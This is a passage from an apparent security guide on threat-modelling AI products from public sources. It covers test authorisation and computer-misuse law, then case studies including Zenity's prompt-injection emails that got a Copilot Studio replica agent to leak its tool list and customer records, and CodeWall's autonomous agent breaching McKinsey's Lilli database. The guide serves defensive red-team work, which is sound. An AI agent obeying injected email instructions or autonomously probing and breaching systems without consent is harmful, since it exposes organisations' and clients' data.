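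Ajayi requires explicit written authorisation for testing in production, on real users or on third-party services, and also for model extraction, destructive use of tools, social engineering and attempts to exhaust costly resources. The insurer's mailbox receives mail from real claimants, so a careless test could fall under several of these. The written rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do, should cover:

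- the accounts and data that testers may use
- limits on the rate and cost of requests
- prohibited content
- how testers store and delete evidence
- emergency contacts and the conditions for stopping
- who cleans up afterwards

Cleaning up takes more thought than it does after an ordinary test. If the assistant saves every case for later use, a test email could influence real claims months later, so someone must be able to delete it from the saved cases.

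The result also depends on how much help the testers get. A black-box test uses only what an outside user can reach, a grey-box test adds some internal information, such as logs or architecture documents, and a white-box test adds source code and full configuration. For the false-payment path, a grey-box test with the claims system's logs probably gives the most useful evidence for the effort. Without the logs, testers might believe a reply that confirms a higher payment. Ajayi tells testers to verify the actual change rather than infer a compromise from the model's text. The model's reply may describe an update that the claims system refused, or omit one that went through.

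A clean result covers only the attacks the testers tried, on the version and settings they tested. The vendor can change the model a week later, so when the insurer negotiates the test, it should ask for notice of such changes and agree with the vendor which ones would require a new test.

### Terms of service and disclosure programmes

Many vendors' terms prohibit reverse engineering, automated probing or security testing without consent. Breaking them is mainly a contractual matter, but the vendor may suspend the account, which would immediately disrupt an insurer that has moved its claims work to the assistant. The terms are also evidence of what the vendor has authorised, which matters in criminal law.

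A vulnerability disclosure programme can give standing permission to test, but one written for the vendor's website may not cover its AI features. The team should check whether the policy lists the assistant and whether it accepts prompt injection reports or only conventional software flaws. Some programmes accept injections that expose data or trigger an action, but exclude those that only make the model produce offensive text. The policy may also require testers to use their own accounts, which rules out testing another customer's agent.

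A policy's safe-harbour wording protects researchers from legal action, but the extent of the protection depends on the exact words. A vendor that writes "we consider research under this policy to be authorised" gives consent, while one that writes "we will not take legal action" only promises not to sue and leaves open whether the access was authorised. Neither sentence binds a prosecutor or covers the model provider or the vendor's other customers. If a customer built the agent on the vendor's platform, researchers may need that customer's consent too.

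### Computer-misuse law in 2026

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it has not consented. A researcher who emails the insurer's assistant without the insurer's consent, hoping to make it disclose another customer's claim, could therefore commit the offence even if they planned to report the flaw, because good motives are not a defence.

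The government has promised to change this but has not settled how. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said it was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities (CyberUp Campaign, *Latest News*). CyberUp, which lobbies for such a defence, also reports that MPs withdrew amendments on the subject in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 placed reform of the Act in a new National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). The government said the bill would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the change to the Act as new powers for law enforcement. A later CyberUp post, *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*, still describes the reform as expected.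 Until Parliament passes it, UK testers should assume that only consent protects them.

In January 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, rejected a broad defence, saying it could give criminals a loophole. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes how Portugal has tried to avoid this by attaching conditions. Researchers there must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, cause no harm and, within ten days of the problem being fixed, delete any data they obtained.

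US law gives security researchers less protection than CyberUp implies by listing the country among those that already protect them. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second prohibition to cover people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they were entitled to see. The court did not decide whether a contract can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can, so the legal effect of a vendor's terms of service remains uncertain. The test is hard to apply to prompt injection, because the attacker may not enter a forbidden area themselves but instead get an agent with wider access to fetch the data.

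In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it. Even a statutory defence like the one CyberUp wants would help a tester only after somebody had accused them. The insurer has a contract with the vendor and can ask for written permission, which is safer and easier to get.

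## The Copilot Studio case, from promotional video to tested replica

The published case that follows this method most closely began in October 2024, when Microsoft advertised Copilot Studio with a video of an agent built for the consulting firm McKinsey. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, worked out a likely design from the video, built a smaller copy and attacked it. Zenity does not report testing McKinsey's own agent.

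### What Microsoft showed

Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, demonstrated the agent at an event in London on 21 October (Microsoft, 2024). Three days later he repeated the demonstration in Berlin, during a keynote by chief executive Satya Nadella. According to the transcript, *AI Tour Keynote* (Nadella, 2024), the agent starts when an email arrives from a prospective client. It picks out the important details, matches them to McKinsey's internal categories and searches a skills database for the right partner. It then emails that partner a summary and a suggested next step. In one run the partner had left the firm, so the agent asked a human manager for another name.

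Spataro also opened the agent's settings. The audience saw its plain-language instructions, its email trigger and its knowledge sources, which were a Word document, a SharePoint site and a database.

Press reports of the London event describe further functions. According to ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview*, the agent compares each request with similar client engagements. A Reuters story carried by TechCentral says it checks the history of contacts and schedules a follow-up meeting, and Computing's *Microsoft showcases virtual employees as it opens AI tour* says it replies to messages. These reports all stem from one launch, but their differences matter to an analyst because a reply or a meeting invitation could carry text out of the firm. The Berlin transcript mentions neither.

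The sources also disagree about how finished the agent was. In its launch post, Microsoft described a pilot in which administrative work "could be reduced" by 30 per cent, but in its account of the London event it wrote that the agent was already saving McKinsey 30 per cent in overhead costs. ITPro reported an estimate that partners could spend 30 per cent less time on filing client engagements. An evidence log would include all three claims and list the agent as a pilot.

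### From the video to a copy

Sharbat (2025) gives the video's title as "Unlock Autonomous Agent Capabilities with Copilot Studio" in *A Copilot Studio Story*, a repost of the first of Zenity's two articles on the case. According to that first article, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the researchers gathered from the video that the agent watches an inbox for client requests, looks up the client's previous engagements and emails the most suitable consultant, all in the background.

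Their copy kept this sequence but replaced the systems they could not see. Zenity's researchers substituted Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, for McKinsey's databases and gave the agent a tool for fetching records from it. They replaced the skills database with an uploaded file of about ten rows that named the employee responsible for each customer account. They wrote their own instructions for the agent and checked that it behaved as expected before they attacked it.

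Zenity calls the original a customer service agent, whereas Microsoft presented it as a way to speed up client onboarding. The difference affects the threat model because a company can limit a support inbox to registered customers, but an inbox for prospective clients has to accept email from strangers.

Zenity did not grade its inferences. The table applies the four confidence labels to them, using what was public in October 2024.

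| Inference about McKinsey's agent | Public evidence | Zenity's copy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email starts it | Spataro showed the trigger | Starts on each email to one inbox | Stated |
| Strangers can start it | The emails come from prospective clients | Inbox open to anyone | Implied |
| It reads past engagements | Press reports of the London event | Salesforce tool that fetches records | Stated |
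| It can fetch other clients' records in bulk | It compares requests with similar engagements | Tool that returned many records at once | Guess |
| It has a directory of who handles what | The skills database | Small file of account owners | Stated |
| It sends email | Spataro described it sending one | Email tool | Stated |
| It can write to any address | The recipient changes with each request | Tool that accepted outside addresses | Guess |
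| Nobody approves each email | It asks a manager only when stuck | No approval step | Implied |

The theft that Zenity later demonstrated depends on both guesses being true, so the attack path against McKinsey's agent was a guess, even though half the entries in the table are stated rather than guessed.

These guesses were reasonable. Microsoft had been promoting this kind of agent since its Build conference earlier that year, when it described one that reacts to an email, looks up the sender and reads their previous messages (Microsoft, 2024). ITPro quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft vice president, giving "never send an email to this address" as an example of an instruction a customer might write to limit recipients. An instruction like that would not have stopped an attacker who could mislead the model. But McKinsey may have restricted the tool itself to its own partners' addresses, which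 is all the demonstrated task requires. Nothing in the public record rules this out, and it would have blocked the leak Zenity found.

By contrast, it mattered little whether Zenity had chosen the right database. An attacker does not need to know beforehand that a company uses Salesforce, because the agent may reveal it.

### What the copy gave away

Each attack was an email from an outside address to the inbox the agent monitored. The sender needed no account or password, and nobody at the receiving end clicked or approved anything. The emails contained instructions made to look as if they came from the agent's owner.

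The first email made the agent send the attacker the names of its knowledge sources. A slightly altered second email returned a list of its tools, including the email tool, the Salesforce tool and an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses. With those names, the researchers obtained the whole file of account owners and then customer records from Salesforce, according to the second of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* posts. The replica had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

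Zenity's description of the last step as the theft of an "entire CRM" (customer relationship management system) goes beyond the evidence it reports. The researchers received dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email, from a test system whose size they don't give. They estimate that the agent can leak about 100 rows of a knowledge file at a time. At that rate, copying a table of 10,000 clients would take about 100 emails, which an attacker could easily automate but the victim might notice.

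The posts don't report how often each attack succeeded. One success is enough to show that the platform allowed the theft, but not how many emails a real attacker would have had to send. The researchers also knew something an outsider might not. The first email, printed in Sharbat's repost, already names the internal search tool that, according to the article, they discovered from the second. They may have known the name from building the agent or from earlier work. An outsider without it would probably have needed a few more tries.

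### The report to Microsoft and the fix

Because Zenity had built its copy in Copilot Studio, the experiment tested Microsoft's real platform as well as an imitation of McKinsey's agent. The researchers could therefore report a flaw in a live product, and Zenity gives these dates for what followed in 2025:

- 21 February: Zenity reports the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center.
- 28 February: Microsoft opens a case.
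- 13 March: Microsoft confirms the behaviour.
- 24 April: Microsoft issues a fix and closes the case.
- 25 April: Zenity tests the fix and finds that it works.
- 28 April: Microsoft awards a bounty of $8,000 and rates the flaw critical, with information disclosure as its impact.

The fix came 62 days after the first report. Microsoft had told customers in its launch post that the platform came with measures to reduce risks such as prompt injection, but these did not stop an attack sent in a plain email.

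Microsoft did not explain the fix to Zenity. From its own tests, Zenity concludes that Microsoft mainly added a filter meant to stop prompt injections before they reach the agent. Zenity also makes the stronger claim that Microsoft had in effect blacklisted its particular emails, but it does not publish tests that would distinguish a blacklist from a trained classifier, which can also catch some injections it has never seen. Zenity says that prompt injection remains possible because an attacker can always rephrase, which is true of either kind of filter. After the fix, an agent of this design could still read strangers' email, fetch customer records and write to outside addresses.

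Later work on the same platform gives Zenity's warning some support. Tenable published its experiment with the travel agent in December 2025, more than seven months after the fix. Its researchers typed their requests into a conversation instead of emailing them to a monitored inbox, so their success does not show that the filter on incoming email had failed.

In January 2026, Microsoft itself described an agent much like Zenity's copy (Microsoft, 2026). The agent runs whenever a message reaches an invoice mailbox, and it can search a file of finance policies, write to customer records and email a confirmation to the sender. In a scenario Microsoft calls realistic, a stranger hides instructions in an invoice email that make the agent search its files for unrelated sensitive information and email back the results.

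Microsoft's remedy in that article is a check while the agent runs. Before Copilot Studio uses any tool or searches any source, it sends the planned action and its parameters to Defender, Microsoft's security product, along with the results of earlier steps and the context of the email that started the run. Defender then allows or blocks the action. In the invoice scenario it blocks the search, so the agent never reads the file. This check can catch an injection that the filter missed, and it examines what the agent is about to do instead of how the email is worded. But Defender still has to judge whether an action is suspicious, and the article gives no figures for how often it judges correctly. Limiting who the email tool can send to would not depend on that judgement.

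### How much the case proves

The finding about the platform is well supported. The dates, the rating and the bounty all come from Zenity, but Microsoft could easily have contradicted a false account, and it later published a warning to customers about nearly the same scenario. A company also has little reason to rate a flaw in its own product as critical unless its engineers agree it is serious.

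The finding about McKinsey is much weaker, and Zenity presents an inference as fact. In the second post, the researchers advise readers not to let just anyone trigger their agents, "like McKinsey did" when it set up its own to respond to any email. But the demonstration showed only that an email from a prospective client started the agent. McKinsey might have filtered the inbox first, limited where the agent could send email, or given it narrower access to its records than Zenity's Salesforce tool allowed. It might also have changed the design after the pilot.

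Zenity also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* advertises a product that checks the tool calls of Copilot Studio agents, and illustrates the danger with a customer service agent that Zenity demonstrated at the Black Hat conference in 2025. It calls that agent "misconfigured", whereas the first research post had warned that agents are unsafe "even if you build them just right".

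The two descriptions lead to different advice. If the fault lay in the configuration, customers could fix it themselves, and Zenity does recommend listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That works for a support inbox with known customers, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant for prospective clients. The owner of such an agent would instead have to limit which records it can access and whom it can write to.

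The most useful sceptical reading is Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). It was probably written by Tony Redmond (2025), who posted a link to it on Microsoft's community forum the day it was published. He is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because he has seen too many exaggerated to promote the company behind them, but he takes this one seriously because Microsoft did.

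That is a good reason to believe in the flaw, but Microsoft's reaction does not show what McKinsey's settings were. Redmond makes no claim about them, and his lessons apply to any organisation that lets its staff build agents. He thinks blocking Copilot Studio would be an overreaction, and suggests limiting who may build agents and reviewing each one before publication. He also doubts that logs would reveal an attack afterwards, since an investigator would have to find one record of stolen customer data among a mass of ordinary ones. The activity page in Spataro's demonstration gives an idea of the scale, with almost 1,300 completed sessions and 33 in progress.

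### The same case in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS lists the experiment as case study AML.CS0037. PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, classifies it as an exercise and shows that Zenity built the target. The record divides the attack into 14 steps and links them to 12 techniques.

In the record's first step, which appears in neither of Zenity's posts, the researchers search the target organisation's website for support addresses that an AI agent might manage, then send emails and look for signs of an agent in the automatic replies. The posts assume that the attacker has already found the inbox. The researchers had set up the inbox themselves and had no need to search for it, so the step may have been added to make the case read as a complete attack. Zenity may also have given MITRE details that it left out of the posts.

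Zenity's posts describe emails to its own agent, but anyone who follows the record's opening step against a real organisation would need permission. PromptRiskDB dates the case to 1 June 2025, more than five weeks after Microsoft's fix, so a reader who relies on the date alone could think the flaw was still open.

The ATLAS entry is not independent confirmation either. MITRE ATLAS credits Zenity as a partner in developing the group of agent attack techniques it added in September 2025, which includes ways to discover an agent's knowledge sources, tools and triggers and to steal data through its tools. PromptRiskDB lists Zenity's experiment as an example of one of these techniques, the discovery of tool definitions, which has the maturity label "Demonstrated". The posts, the case study and the technique therefore count as one source in an evidence log.

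## What an announcement cannot show

Zenity had to guess whom McKinsey's agent could email because nobody had published that information. An analyst can also be wrong about what a vendor did publish, if the vendor edited the demonstration, exaggerated a claim or changed the product after launch. The most serious weakness may be an ordinary programming mistake that the vendor hasn't noticed and so couldn't have announced.

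### Edited demonstrations

In December 2023 Google promoted its new Gemini model with a video in which the model appeared to watch and listen to a person in real time. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", Fortune (2023) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that the spoken prompts were dubbed in later.

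An analyst working from the video would have drawn a camera and a microphone feeding the model continuously. Anyone in view or within earshot could then have added to the model's input, for instance by holding up a written instruction. In the setup Google used, only the person who chose the pictures and typed the prompts could add to the input. The analyst would also have wrongly assumed that the model reacted to events in the room, when it answered typed requests.

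In the video's YouTube description, quoted by Android Authority, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delay and shortened the answers, but did not mention that nobody had spoken to the model. A post for developers, published at about the same time, gave a fuller explanation. A disclaimer about any edit is therefore a reason to find the technical documentation before relying on a video for triggers, inputs or timing.

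The insurer's team should take the same care with their own vendor's video, in which a draft reply appears a few seconds after a stranger's email. If the vendor cut out a ten-minute wait, the assistant may run on a schedule. Vendors often cut waiting time for harmless reasons and don't always disclose it. If an on-screen clock jumps between the request and the answer, that is a sign of an edit.

### Overstated automation and hidden workers

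Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold Presto Voice, which takes customers' orders at drive-through restaurants. In filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found this claim false in its order of 14 January 2025, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, which describes three versions of the product.

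| Version | Where and when | Who or what took the order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's technology | Presto's largest customer, from November 2021 | Software owned and run by another firm, Hi Auto, with some help from human agents |
| Presto's original technology | Most other restaurants, from September 2022 | Software turned speech into text, and a person entered every order |
| Presto's advanced technology | A few pilot restaurants, from June 2023 | Software entered some orders, and a person entered about 70 per cent |

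The people entering the orders worked elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India. They read the customer's words on a screen and typed the order into the ordering system. Software then read a confirmation aloud to the customer.

An analyst working from Presto's announcements would have drawn a model with write access to the ordering system, but in the original in-house version only the workers had that access. The analyst would probably have ranked spoken prompt injection near the top of the list of threats, although it could have misled only a person. The diagram would also have omitted the workers' logins and the flow of orders to other countries. For the largest customer, the analyst would have placed the speech software at Presto, but it was at Hi Auto.

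Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 per cent at its largest customer's restaurants. The unclear meaning of these rates was the sign of the hidden workers. They counted every order that restaurant staff had not touched, even if workers elsewhere had helped. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask whether any person, whoever employs them, sees or enters data before the action takes effect.

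The supplier's role was harder to spot. In a January 2022 press release, Presto mentioned once that it had developed the product in partnership with Hi Auto. Few readers would have concluded that Hi Auto's technology ran every unit then in commercial use. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank who had analysed a Presto filing still had to ask whether the supplier provided the underlying AI.

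Even Presto's corrections were confusing. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70 per cent of orders needed a human agent. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few pilot restaurants, and that human agents handled every order at most of the others. By then it knew that the SEC was investigating. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC's order imposed no fine. The findings are still credible, because the SEC quotes messages in which Presto executives raised the problem. One complained in January 2023 that the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

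The case suggests that a person could be performing any function where a short delay would go unnoticed. The insurer's vendor might employ people to write or correct the draft replies. If so, people who aren't on the diagram can read claimants' medical details. The subprocessor list may name an outsourcing firm, but it won't include the vendor's own employees.

### Changes after the launch

McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, is a different product from the client agent that Zenity imitated. In 2023, McKinsey's *Meet Lilli, our generative AI tool* described Lilli as a search tool that found the five to seven items most relevant to an employee's question, summarised them and linked to them. The collection was to hold more than 100,000 documents and interview transcripts, and McKinsey had staff who removed confidential client information from such material.

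By January 2025, the partner in charge of Lilli was calling it an "orchestration layer" that coordinated many kinds of knowledge, and about 2,500 employees were testing its agents, according to a McKinsey podcast (2025). That June, El Chmouri (2025) reported in *McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals* that Lilli was the only AI tool into which employees could enter confidential client data. An analyst who relied on the launch post would have modelled Lilli as a library of cleaned research and missed the client data, probably the most valuable thing in the system.

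About a year after the launch, a McKinsey case study listed agents and better slide-building among upcoming features. When a log entry marked "Promised" is more than a few months old, the team should check whether the feature has since been released.

### Settings and parts the vendor doesn't control

Manuals describe the settings a vendor ships or recommends, but the customer may have chosen others. Some customers choose stricter settings, as McKinsey may have done with its email tool, and others keep defaults they should have changed. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

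An analyst working from the manual would have assumed that a login protected each of these gateways, but almost 300 of them had no login or a useless one. The scan covered only gateways exposed to the internet, so it can't be used to estimate the rate inside company networks. Public documents give little warning of this error. An instruction to change a key before going live is a hint, because some customers will skip it, but the only real check is to inspect the installation.

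A company may not know every part of the AI products it runs. Some products contain the LiteLLM gateway, so it can be running where nobody deliberately installed it, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point reported that a user with the lowest level of access could reach the gateway's administrative functions. LiteLLM has since fixed the fault, but customers can't check the gateway's version if they don't know a product contains it. The vendor's open-source licence notices, if it publishes them, may name it.

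### The Lilli breach

On 28 February 2026 an AI agent built by CodeWall, a security start-up, got into Lilli's production database. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no login and no inside knowledge. It found public documentation for Lilli's API, covering more than 200 endpoints (the addresses other software sends requests to). Twenty-two of them accepted requests without a login. Some endpoints, such as a login page, have to be open, but one of these 22 wrote employees' search queries to the database.

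That endpoint was open to SQL injection, the older fault that David C compares with prompt injection. Lilli's developers had used parameterised queries for the values in each request, but the software copied the field names straight into the database command. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries don't protect such names. Error messages revealed more of the command's structure with each attempt, and after 15 attempts the agent was receiving live data.

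CodeWall claims that the agent had full read and write access within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of model tokens. The agent also read individual employees' search histories by exploiting a second common fault, in which an application returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them and changed the advice that McKinsey's consultants received, without altering any code. CodeWall does not claim to have done this.

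The table compares CodeWall's findings with what an analyst could have inferred beforehand.

| Part of Lilli | Public description before the breach | Label | What CodeWall reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Finds relevant items and links to them | Stated | 3.68 million pieces of documents |
| Stored conversations | None | Typical | 46.5 million messages in plain text |
| Stored client files | Employees enter client data and make slides | Typical | 728,000 files |
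| Agents | In testing in January 2025 | Stated | 384,000 AI assistants |
| Outside model providers | OpenAI and Cohere, in an early 2025 interview | Stated | 1.1 million files passing through outside AI services |
| System prompts | None | Typical | 95 model configurations, in a database the agent could write to |
| API behind the chat window | None | Typical | Over 200 endpoints, 22 without a login |
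| Database command that trusted field names | None | No inference | The way in |

The Stack's article on the breach quoted the interview on model providers with Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief. An analyst who had not seen her remarks earlier would have labelled the providers "typical".

The analyst would have been right about almost every part of the system, including the material an attacker would want. The diagram would have included the API, because most web applications have one. But nothing in the public descriptions distinguished the API from the other parts, and the faulty command behind it could not be seen until somebody sent requests to the API.

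### How much the agent reached

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but not the scale. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, McKinsey said it had fixed the problem within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. According to CodeWall's timeline, CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints and blocked public access to the API documentation the next day. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

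In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, Kiledjian (2026) objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or queries, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent retrieved 46.5 million messages or only counted the rows in a table. Kiledjian also thinks CodeWall gives too little detail to support its claim of full read and write access within two hours and 15 attempts.

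Whether the files themselves were exposed is disputed. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that CodeWall claimed access to a list of file names, and quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files were stored elsewhere and "never at risk". CodeWall's post mentions direct download addresses for anyone who knew where to look. Neither side has published enough to settle this.

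McKinsey's statement is also incomplete, because it covers client information but not internal messages, system prompts or employees' search histories. Its phrase "no evidence" means little unless the logs recorded what the agent read. Consultants use Lilli for client work, so if the agent had opened a large share of the messages, some would almost certainly have contained client information. In CodeWall's favour, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, though it has not endorsed them.

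CodeWall gained from a dramatic account. Price was its only employee in March, according to the Financial Times. By October it had raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cited the McKinsey case. McKinsey confirmed the flaw, but the evidence for the scale of the access is CodeWall's own account.

### How the agent chose its target

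Public information did help with the choice of target. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey on its own, citing the firm's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities and recent updates to Lilli. But Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to find high-profile organisations that had such policies and met a few other criteria. He regards McKinsey's policy as permission for the test, but Kiledjian and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* both question whether it was.

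After publishing the McKinsey post, CodeWall gave its agent data on the response and asked which companies were likely to have the same problems. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the agent named Boston Consulting Group, because McKinsey, Bain and BCG were building the same type of offering. At BCG it found an endpoint that ran database commands without a login. Bain was the next target. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, most of Bain's public systems were properly locked, but the agent got into one platform within 18 minutes using login details left in a public JavaScript file.

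In all three cases, public facts suggested which company to look at, and the agent found the fault only by probing the company's systems. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and has little reason to publish failures, so three successes don't show how often a company chosen from public facts turns out to be vulnerable.

### Whether the method misses what matters

After the Lilli breach, one could object that threat modelling from public documents finds interesting AI attacks while real intruders get in through ordinary software. D'Angelo and Kiledjian both classify the breach as a conventional application security failure. The objection is correct about the point of entry. Public documents would not have revealed the faulty database command, and an analyst who spent two weeks on prompt injection would have studied the wrong threat.

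But the objection assumes that a dangerous attack needs a software fault. In Zenity's attack on its Copilot Studio agent, the inbox and the tools all worked as designed. A scanner that looks for missing logins or SQL injection would have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the combination of trigger, permissions and output, which an analyst can infer from a video and a manual.

The diagram also helps with attacks that begin in ordinary software, because it shows what an intruder would gain. D'Angelo calls this the "blast radius" and considers it the part of the Lilli case that was specific to AI. Without knowing of any flaw, an analyst could have asked where Lilli kept its system prompts, who could change them and whether a change would leave a record. CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian finds this too absolute, because it depends on how the owner has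 set up the database's logging. A buyer can ask any vendor whether prompt changes are recorded.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that OWASP ZAP, a widely used scanner, missed it too. Price sells an alternative to these methods, but his claim is plausible because the flaw was in an unusual place, the field names. A clean penetration test is therefore not enough to remove a threat from the list, and neither is a reassuring launch post.

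| Risk | What public documents can contribute | What can find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text steers a model that can act | The whole path, with labels | A replica, then an authorised test |
| An intruder reads or rewrites stored prompts and records | What the system probably stores and who would suffer | Questions about storage, access and logging |
| An endpoint lacks a login | Only that an API probably exists | An authorised test of every endpoint |
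| A database command trusts its input | Nothing | Code review, and tests that vary field names as well as values |
| One user can open another's records | Which records are worth protecting | Two test accounts |
| A customer leaves a default key in place | The setting, if the manual mentions it | A review of the installation |

The insurer can't test the vendor's API without permission, so it should ask for the date and scope of the last penetration test, including whether the test covered the API behind the assistant. It has more freedom to test software it runs itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports Check Point's advice to include model gateways in penetration tests and to confirm in practice that restrictions on users with limited roles work.

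## Running the work as a red-team exercise and acting on the result

A team can practise inferring a product's design from its public record. If it practises on a product whose real design later became public, it also learns how often its inferences are wrong. Most published courses teach the related skills but don't have students check their inferences against the real design.

### How courses teach it

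Jason Haddix, who runs the security firm Arcanum, teaches testers how to assess AI products. In *Attacking AI*, Haddix (2025) advertised a two-day class at an OWASP conference and promised a "seven point methodology", but the course page doesn't list the points. The syllabus for a September 2026 class, also called *Attacking AI*, has students learn the common architectures of AI products, then threat model "a real-world enterprise AI deployment scenario" in groups, before they learn any attacks. daily.dev's *Attacking AI*, a short summary of a talk by Haddix, names five stages of his method: finding the inputs, attacking the surrounding systems, getting the product to reveal its instructions, extracting data through retrieval, and moving on to internal systems. A summary on a news aggregator is weak evidence of what he teaches, but public documents can clearly help with the first two stages.

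Outsiders benefit from learning the common architectures first, because they need to know what is usual before they can label something "typical". In *Threat Modeling AI*, a talk for OWASP, Cox (2025) likewise taught that predictive, generative and agentic systems each have standard patterns.

TryHackMe's *AI Threat Modelling* is a 60-minute online lesson set in an invented company with a customer chatbot, a recommendation engine and a fraud detector. The lesson describes all three, so learners don't have to work out what they contain. They apply STRIDE to each system, look up matching techniques in MITRE ATLAS, then choose risks from OWASP's list, assign them to components and justify their choices. A table in the lesson lists the components where each OWASP risk arises, and an outside analyst who has inferred a component can read it in reverse to find the associated risks. For example,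 a searchable document store brings risks of indirect prompt injection, weaknesses in the store itself and misinformation from outdated documents. The table follows OWASP's 2025 list, so a team should check it against the August 2026 edition.

In *SEC536*, a three-day course from the training company SANS, Nethercott and Douglas teach a more active kind of reconnaissance. Students learn to identify the software behind an AI application from outside, including the model behind an API, and practise on lab systems. Most of this is testing rather than reading, because students send requests to the target. SANS promises that the course will help organisations "validate vendor claims with attacker-side evidence". A buyer could do this once it has finished reading and has permission to test.

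Several workshops give students the architecture at the start. *Threat Modeling for AI Systems*, a four-hour exercise for eight groups, assigns each group one trust boundary and provides a system diagram with hints. Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems* ends with a workshop on the assets, trust boundaries and attack paths of a fictional system. In *Week-4*, a course lab, students draw their own diagram of a customer support chatbot, with the instruction that there are "no right or wrong answers". Students therefore can't find out whether their diagram resembles a real product, though the advice is reasonable for beginners because people interpret a system differently.

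None of these outlines clearly describes an exercise that starts from a vendor's announcements alone. Haddix's group exercise might, but the syllabus doesn't specify what students receive. No one else seems to have published one, though security firms may well run them privately.

### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's AI Red Team recommends starting an exercise with the possible harms rather than a list of attacks. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to identify what could go wrong for people or organisations, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They anticipate those harms by considering what the system can do and where people use it.

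Testers can save effort by considering what the system can do. A large model may follow instructions written in base64, which represents data as ordinary characters, but a small model may not understand base64, so testing it with encoded instructions would probably waste time. Where people use the system determines how much a failure matters. The same model could help someone write stories or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the patient records could be far more serious. An outside team usually knows more about the use than about the model, because vendors advertise what a product is for and often leave out which model it runs on.

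The Microsoft team describes an attack in terms of the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For the insurer's false-payment path, the entries might be:

- System: the claims assistant, with the mailbox and the claims system.
- Actor: a customer who wants a larger payout.
- Technique: indirect prompt injection by email.
- Weakness: the assistant can change a field that affects payment.
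- Impact: the insurer pays too much.

A customer with no malicious intent could cause the same wrong payment by pasting an old email into a new claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues test for such accidental failures.

Their advice rests on experience, and they don't compare it with the results of teams that started from attack techniques. They also test their own company's products, so they can probably find out what a system does more easily than an outsider can. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) provides some independent support. In its industrial case study, participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left risk until the end. The risk-last group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early, and both groups found high-priority threats at about the same rate. Starting from harm may therefore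 take longer, but a red team with two weeks would still prefer the longer list of serious threats.

### A half-day exercise

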